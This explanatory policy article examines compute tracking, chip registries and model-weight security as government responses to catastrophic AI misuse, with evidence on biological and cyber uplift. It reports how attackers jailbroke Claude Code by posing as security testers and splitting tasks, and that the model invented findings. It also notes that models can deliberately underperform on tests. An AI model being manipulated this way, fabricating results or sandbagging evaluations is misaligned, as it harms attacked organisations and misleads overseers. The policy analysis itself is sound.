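# Tracking AI Hardware and Securing Model Weights as Government Policy Against Catastrophic Misuse

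## What do these proposals ask for, and which dangers are they meant to reduce?

Compute tracking and weight security are two policies that some researchers, lawmakers and companies want governments to adopt for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Compute tracking would let a government know who holds large amounts of AI hardware and what the biggest computing jobs on it are. Weight security would require developers to protect their trained models from theft. Advocates pair the two because both aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would commit catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, chiefly through biological, chemical or cyber attack.

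### Models, weights and chips

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer passes vast amounts of text, images or other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers then usually refine the model, for instance to make it follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, which takes much less computation than the main training run. The final weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has that file can run and modify the model without the developer's help or consent.

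Training and running an AI model both require compute, which refers to both the amount of calculation and the hardware that performs it. The amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Calculation on that scale requires specialised AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers link thousands of these chips into a cluster to work on one job, and house the cluster in a data centre with a large power supply. Most developers rent this hardware over a network. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China.

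Training a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, takes far more compute than generating one answer with it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models at tens of millions of dollars and described running them as vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. They can seldom run one on a home computer, though, because frontier models tend to need the kind of hardware that cloud companies rent out.

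### The two demands

The hardware proposals are meant to let governments know who holds large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are, and who is using them for very large jobs, above all for training frontier models. Compute reporting requires developers and data-centre owners to tell the government about large training runs or large clusters. A chip registry tracks the chips themselves. The Next Web's *AI chip tags can fight espionage from hostile states, report says* (2024) describes a version in which each chip carries a unique identifier, producers and sellers report every transfer, and regular audits keep the records accurate. For rented chips, know-your-customer checks require a cloud company to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer.

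A report of a training run does not give a government the power to stop the run. The government would need another law to do that, such as a licensing scheme, which some advocates also want.

The proposals would require developers to protect model weights from theft to a minimum standard set by the government, rather than let them decide for themselves how much to spend on protection. Belfield describes a gradual approach in which companies first tell the government about their digital and physical protections. The rules then grow stricter as models become more capable, perhaps following the five-level scale drawn up by the research organisation RAND. A rule against theft would not stop developers from publishing their own weights, or restrict what customers do with a model they reach through an ordinary account.

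### Where the package came from

These proposals took their present shape between July 2023 and September 2024. A paper by Anderljung and colleagues had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. It addressed three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, determined users can get around its safeguards, and a model can spread quickly once it exists. It proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting to let regulators see what developers were building, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences.

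In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made some of these proposals mandatory. It required US companies to tell the government about their training of models above a compute threshold, how they protected the weights, and the size and location of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Sastry and colleagues made the case for monitoring hardware, since chips are physical objects that officials can count, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Their list of options includes mandatory reporting and an international chip registry, as well as far more intrusive measures such as switching chips off remotely. They did not recommend any of these options and disagreed among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. They also warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and a concentration of power.

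The widest version came from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered a regime in which the US government would track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier systems, and would also license the spread of those systems. They concluded that existing law could not support the complete regime, which would almost certainly need new legislation. Licensing spread is a large addition because it would cover the open publication of weights, which a rule against theft does not.

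Belfield later sorted the duties then emerging in law into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, informing it about security, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. All but the last are part of tracking AI hardware and securing model weights.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, but it recommends lighter measures than mandates. It wants intelligence agencies to share what they know about threats with the companies, the government to help develop best practices, and the law to require public disclosure and protect whistleblowers.

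### Four routes to catastrophic misuse

An attacker can obtain a dangerous capability by using a developer's hosted service, stealing model weights, downloading openly released weights, or training a model. Tracking hardware and securing weights would address some of these routes much more than others.

A hosted model runs on machines its developer controls, and an attacker sends it requests like any other user and must get past trained refusals, filters and monitoring. People do get past these safeguards, often with "jailbreaks", prompts that lead a model to act in ways its developer has tried to prevent. Anderljung and colleagues called reliable prevention an open technical challenge. After a failure, the developer can still close the account, repair the safeguard or withdraw the model.

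A thief who copies the weights escapes all of this, and the theft can happen before the developer releases the model. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms, according to Anderljung and colleagues.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so no one needs to steal them. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can remove these models' safeguards and run copies on private systems where no one can monitor them. The developer also permanently loses the ability to ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind closed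 frontier models in cyber ability.

The hardware needed to train a frontier model from scratch puts it beyond almost any attacker except a state. Two things weaken this barrier. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that other developers commonly matched or bettered newly announced results within one to two years. A narrow model can also be dangerous with far less compute. The same paper cites researchers who used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find and obtained over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The output was a list with predicted toxicities, and someone would still have had to make the substances, but a government that watched only large clusters would have had no reason to notice the work.

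| Route | Government knowledge of hardware | Required protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Stolen weights | Indirect: may reveal a thief who needs many chips to run the model | Direct: this is its purpose |
| Openly released weights | Indirect: may reveal very heavy use, misses light use | None: the developer gives the file away |
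| Attacker's own training | Direct for large training runs, none for small specialised models | Indirect: denies the attacker a stolen model to build on |

Neither tracking hardware nor securing weights directly stops misuse of a hosted service. Securing weights can help indirectly, because an attacker who can't steal or download an equally capable model has to use the service, where the developer can monitor for misuse. How much this helps depends on how good the monitoring is.

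### Evidence on biological misuse

The results of written tests are more alarming. AISI reports that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions, on which the experts scored 38%, and that the models' performance in chemistry is catching up fast. It adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match a PhD researcher's laboratory support.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge carries over to laboratory work. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had no teacher or written protocol. They attempted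 five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, so the conditions were closer to using a stolen or open-weight model than a public chatbot.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with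 a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a small loss to a more than twofold gain. The models frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This is good evidence against the strong claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a competent virologist, but weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper limit of their pooled estimate for the three core tasks is 2.35-fold, which would raise the share of novices who finish from the control group's 6.6% to about 15%.

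The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate exercises that they never had to combine into one project, so success in the trial falls far short of making a weapon. The participants were also novices, so the trial did not measure how much a model helps a group that already includes a biologist. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people are better at spotting a wrong answer and asking the right next question. The trial did not cover any model released after August 2025, and the researchers advise against reading their result as a worst case.

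### Evidence on cyber misuse

The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and shows faster change. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a test on a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also solved a second simulated network that no earlier model had solved. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports,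 using AISI's figures, that by July GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing the 32 steps.

These networks were easy targets because the model began with access to them, no defenders fought back, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The security company Irregular found a similar limit in a newer model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* judged that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems, but that the capabilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Taking control of an office network also falls short of mass harm, and none of these tests measured whether a model could bring down a power grid or a hospital system for long enough to kill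 people.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced the model. Sceptics answered that GPT-5.5 performed about as well across a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results fit that objection, but they make the danger look more widespread, not smaller, because two companies had reached much the same level within weeks of each other.

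The best-documented early case of misuse outside the laboratory is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. They claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security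 software.

This account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own service. The operators were trying to gather intelligence rather than cause destruction. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

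The group in this case used a hosted model, and nothing in Anthropic's account involves stolen weights or a large cluster of the group's own. A chip registry would have had nothing to record, and stronger protection of the weights would have made no difference. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days of investigation, after some of the intrusions had succeeded. It could do this because the model ran on its own service, and it could not have cut off a group running a downloaded or stolen copy in the same way.

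## Why start with computing power, and does it still signal danger?

A government that wants to know who is building frontier models could track the data, algorithms, skilled people or compute that go into them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most practical of these to govern. They also explain why a government would monitor development instead of waiting to punish harmful use. Running a model takes so much less hardware than training it that officials would struggle to find every copy. A single dangerous output, such as the design of a pathogen, can also spread far beyond the computer that produced it.

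The case for starting with computing power rests on four practical claims about hardware and one claim about danger: that models trained with more compute can do more harm. The practical claims have held up fairly well, but the claim about danger was always approximate, and changes in how developers build models have weakened it.

### Four properties of hardware

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields, and their owners need permits and a large power connection. Satellite images do not show what the chips are doing, though, and most data centres run other work alongside AI. An owner could also build a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. To learn about a particular training run, a government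 would need information from the owner.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has a limited output, so two users cannot both have all of it, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same data or algorithm at once. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

Officials can also measure hardware by the number of chips and their speed, memory and bandwidth. But they have no good measure of a researcher's talent, and civil liberties limit how far they may track people.

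Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government could therefore learn about most new chips from a handful of firms. This advantage may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is already shrinking.

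Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the alternatives as follows. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can the holder withhold it? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can officials count it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
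| Do few suppliers control it? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

### From the size of a model to a number of chips

A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts. For the usual kind of language model, the standard approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

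A model with one trillion parameters, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP. This was the main compute threshold in President Biden's revoked order, and it is ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but in a large cluster it is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory or other chips. At 40% utilisation, it completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. At the power consumption that Sastry and colleagues used, those chips would draw about 37 megawatts.

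Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assume a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, the example run would cost about $125 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Their estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is $70 million, which implies that they expect each chip to do more computation per hour. Few organisations could afford either amount.

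The arithmetic is simple, but a law has to define its inputs. Many current models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that existing rules do not specify how to count such models. If a model uses only a tenth of its parameters on each token, counting just those parameters gives a tenth of the compute that counting all of them would.

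Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, also ask what counts toward a compute threshold. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so does the lost work count? Should the total include compute that another model used to write training data? How should it treat a model that continues to learn after release? They expect US states to answer differently, and companies to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

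Heim and Koessler think these details matter less than they appear to, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a disagreement over a factor of two shifts the date when frontier models cross the threshold by about six months. This argument works for companies at the frontier, which will soon be far above any fixed threshold, but not for a developer that wants to stay just below it.

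### The link between compute and danger

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, in patterns researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. Each correlation is weaker than the one before. Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm a capability leads to depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but still call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

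Hooker draws a harsher conclusion from much the same facts. She argues that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. Two models with equal training compute also count as equally risky under a threshold, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. This last objection is weaker for stolen or open-weight models, because their users can remove the refusals.

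### Cheaper capabilities

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a GPT-4-level model about fourfold a year. Heim and Koessler cite a separate estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Together, these figures imply that better algorithms alone cut the cost a little under threefold a year.

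At that pace, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in two years and 4 × 10²⁴ in three. The $125 million run would cost about $8 million after two years. These are rough projections from two data sets, but even if the trend were much slower, the compute needed for a given capability would fall below a fixed threshold within a few years.

Hooker offers more direct evidence. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they are based on parameter counts, and by the formula above, a small model trained on many more tokens can use as much compute as a large one.

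Sastry and colleagues reply that better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute. Reaching a given level of ability takes less hardware over time, but reaching the frontier takes more, so the most capable models still come from a few organisations that a government can identify.

The reply works if the aim is early warning. A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a very large model, and a government that knows about that model can test it and prepare. The reply works less well if the aim is to keep the ability away from attackers, because a model that could help someone make a virus does not become harmless when a better model appears. Heim and Koessler point out, however, that the risk from a given capability can still fall over time as society adapts, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

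Because training a model to a given capability takes less and less compute, regulators also face a dilemma. Lowering the threshold each year would keep it at the same level of capability but cover a growing number of small companies and universities. Raising it would keep the number of regulated companies manageable but exempt models that were once a concern. Even a fixed threshold covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

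### Compute outside the main training run

When the first thresholds appeared, nearly all of a model's compute went into pre-training, the long initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers now also improve results by having a finished model do more work on each question, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing many answers and choosing among them. This run-time compute (also called inference compute) does not count towards a training-compute threshold.

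Ord's rule of thumb is that multiplying run-time compute by ten is worth about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual run-time compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above both the US and the European thresholds, although the first model's training compute is far below them.

The rule has limits. Many methods eventually stop benefiting from extra work, though OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its small o1-mini. The gains are also largest for tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A computer can check a software flaw more easily than a method for growing a virus, which can take weeks to test in a laboratory. Run-time compute therefore seems more likely to undermine thresholds for cyber misuse than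 for biological misuse.

Run-time compute also costs money on every use. Ord infers that if most of a model's ability came from run-time compute, stolen weights would be worth less, because the thief would have to pay for the chips to run the model. This expense protects against large-scale misuse, such as thousands of simultaneous attacks, but someone who needed good answers to only a few hard questions could still afford them.

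Ord sees a problem in principle with counting run-time compute toward the threshold. A training threshold identifies a model that could be dangerous, while a combined one would depend on how each customer used the model. He suggests that lawmakers could keep the 10²⁶ threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, though the lower threshold would be harder to define.

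Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the successful attempts, is easier for a law to count because it happens before release. It is part of post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan say post-training used to take about 1% of training compute and took perhaps 10 to 20% by 2025. The preamble to the EU's AI Act asks developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in their count. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because post-training then used so little compute, but its growth has weakened that advice.

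So has their 2024 expectation that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, which Ball and Ramakrishnan describe as significantly better than any other frontier model, especially in mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models in those fields, and its successor, o3-mini, soon matched o1. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train these models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small versions are unlikely to have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP.

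Developers can also make small, capable models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training the student may take little compute, but the teacher will often be large enough for the government to know about. A compute threshold can then give warning that small models with the same ability may follow, but it will not show who makes them.

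### Small biological models and scattered data centres

Some dangerous models may take far less computing power to train than frontier models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, according to Sastry and colleagues. Biden's order set a separate threshold at that level for models trained mainly on biological sequences. On the assumptions used above, about 29 H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, which is within reach of a well-funded university department.

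The biological threshold can also be a poor measure of risk. Hooker reports that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without being clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid this lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, since the model would then not count as mainly biological.

Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools. These tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so many more people can build them, and data quality seems to matter more. Researchers have also not established scaling laws for them. Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds therefore applies to general-purpose models, and rules for narrow biological tools would need another basis.

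Developers could also make a large training run harder to notice by dividing it among many sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, so developers put them in one place, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer spread the 29,000 chips from the earlier example over 30 sites, each site would hold fewer than 1,000 chips and draw a little over one megawatt, making it far less conspicuous than a 37-megawatt cluster.

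Splitting a training job across several cloud companies could also defeat those companies' checks. Ansari reports that classifiers that look at power use, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. Their accuracy falls when a job runs across several providers, however, and no one has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* observes that proposed know-your-customer rules also depend on thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required checks only on customers renting enough compute to train a model above its threshold. A customer who rented from several companies might never reach that amount with any one of them.

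Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, though. Sastry and colleagues expect distributed training to remain enormously resource-intensive, so a chip registry would still show a large holding if one owner held all the chips. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for satellite monitoring and rules about large buildings than for a registry.

### What a threshold should set in motion

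Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter. A developer that crossed it would have to notify the government and examine the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which lasting safeguards the law required. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess their risks once they reach 45 million monthly users. The number of users is an easy way to decide which platforms to examine, though it does not prove that a platform is harmful.

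This answers much of Hooker's critique. If crossing the compute threshold leads only to a report, a mistake does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says the downside of registration is that some companies would have to do more paperwork than regulators intended. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

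A compute threshold is harder to justify for requiring weight protection than for requiring a report, because strong security costs far more. Heim and Koessler would still accept one as a precaution, since a thief can steal the weights before testing is finished, but they would let a company relax its protections after showing that the model was safe enough. Using compute as a first filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold altogether, and run-time compute and distillation make such misses more likely.

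Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentile of each year's models, along with an index that combines several measures of performance. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI developer where she then headed a research group, also recommends dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting FLOP. A percentile threshold would keep the share of models covered constant, whereas a fixed threshold would cover a growing share over time. But because a percentile ranks models against each other, a model covered one year could fall outside the rules a few years later even if its abilities had not changed.

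### Capabilities or companies instead

A law could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities in tests, regardless of compute. This would be closer to the actual concern, but testing is difficult. Heim and Koessler explain that a model that fails a test may still have the ability, because a small change in wording can alter the result. A company could also choose easy tests, and a model could deliberately underperform. Above all, no one can test a model before training starts, whereas a developer can calculate compute in advance and secure the weights from the first day.

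Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look. They consider this especially damaging because governments and the public still rely on developers for much of what they know about these risks. Using compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what follows, avoids most of this problem.

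Their own proposal is to regulate the company. For example, they would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that spending changes more slowly than technology and that generalist officials can follow it more easily. Banking and insurance law also often bases a firm's duties on its size.

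The approach would also cover dangers that are not tied to a single model. A spy could steal a valuable training method without touching the weights. An employee could sabotage a company's security systems. Hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, could work together as one powerful system. This broader coverage suits weight security better than a rule limited to a single model, because a company protects its whole network and staff.

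But it is a poor substitute for tracking hardware. The $125 million run in the earlier example is one-eighth of a $1 billion budget, so a company could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and remain exempt. Governments also already know about the companies that spend billions, while compute reporting is partly meant to reveal unexpected developers, including customers who rent chips under an unfamiliar name. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for a combined approach, in which a model's properties would bring its developer under the law and the duties would then cover the whole company.

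### Rules for models in use

If more of a model's power comes from run-time compute, governments could also set rules for that stage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends greater transparency and a search for new technical bottlenecks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is more detailed and classifies 20 mechanisms that could monitor models in use, verify claims about them or enforce limits. It finds that the thresholds in the EU's Act and Biden's order impose no duties based on run-time compute.

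Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are based on commercial technology that a major provider already uses. This doesn't establish that a regulator could depend on it. The ratings rest on evidence from four vendors. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms withstand attempts to defeat them only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Further training can also remove restrictions built into a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. These results favour regulating commercial services over trying to control stolen or downloaded copies.

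Checking run-time use also raises privacy concerns because it may involve reading what millions of people ask, while a report on a training run concerns one company and one large project. And cloud companies would have to separate suspicious activity from a vast number of small automated requests, which is much harder than identifying the few customers who rent thousands of chips for months.

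## What would developers and data-centre owners report to a government?

The United States made the fullest attempt to require reports from developers and data-centre owners, through Executive Order 14110 and a rule the Commerce Department proposed under it. The rule never took effect, but the two documents describe in detail what a report might contain, and lawmakers have since reused their thresholds.

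### The order and the proposed rule

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups. Companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to describe their training plans, state who owned and held the weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

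The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its ability to perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. A company can't know before training whether a model will have this ability, so the order also set interim numerical thresholds. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

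The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey to known developers on 26 January 2024. Its September 2024 Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports. The reporting requirement would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone in the country. The definition of a company included universities.

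A developer would have had to email BIS if it had done a training run above 10²⁶ operations that quarter or planned one within six months. Reports from developers and cluster owners would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify a point. After its first report, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this every quarter until it had gone seven quarters without reportable activity.

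BIS would have asked whether red-teaming showed that a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons. It would also have asked what the company had done about the results, who owned and possessed the model's weights, and which physical and digital measures protected them. The rule set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security would have complied by describing it accurately.

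BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology firms, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies reported, that would be about 330 hours each.

In November 2024 the rule was still a proposal, according to an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A new order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one. The survey of January 2024 therefore seems to be the only collection BIS completed. Its answers were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

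### How many chips make a reportable cluster?

The cluster threshold looks exact, but the number of chips it stands for depends on how precisely they calculate. The speed used earlier for an H100, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, is for numbers 16 bits long. On 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast:

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips at 16-bit precision

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 50,000 chips at 8-bit precision

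Both the order and the proposed rule counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their length in bits. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that the duty did not apply, and BIS could have argued that it did. The proposed rule settled a similar question by excluding "sparsity", a technique in which chips skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia's advertised speeds are twice as high with sparsity, so using those speeds at 8-bit precision would have halved the threshold to 25,000 chips.

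US export rules avoid the precision problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 at both 16-bit precision (1,000 × 16) and 8-bit precision (2,000 × 8). A cluster threshold of 1.6 billion TPP would therefore mean 100,000 H100s at either precision.

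BIS also changed the network condition by dropping the requirement that the machines stand in a single data centre, which would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, and by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The connection only had to be "transitive", so if machine A had a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster. The rule did not specify whether the speed referred to one cable, one chip or a whole server, so owners could have disputed that too.

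A more serious weakness is that a developer can train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster well below the reporting threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that just reaches the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would finish such a run in about 29 days, but a developer can use a smaller cluster for longer. The 100-day run worked out earlier needed roughly 29,000 H100s, which is below the threshold at either precision. The developer would have had to report that run but the hardware's owner would not, so BIS would have had no second report to check against the developer's. To cover the hardware for a 100-day run, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16-bit precision.

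### Comments on the rule

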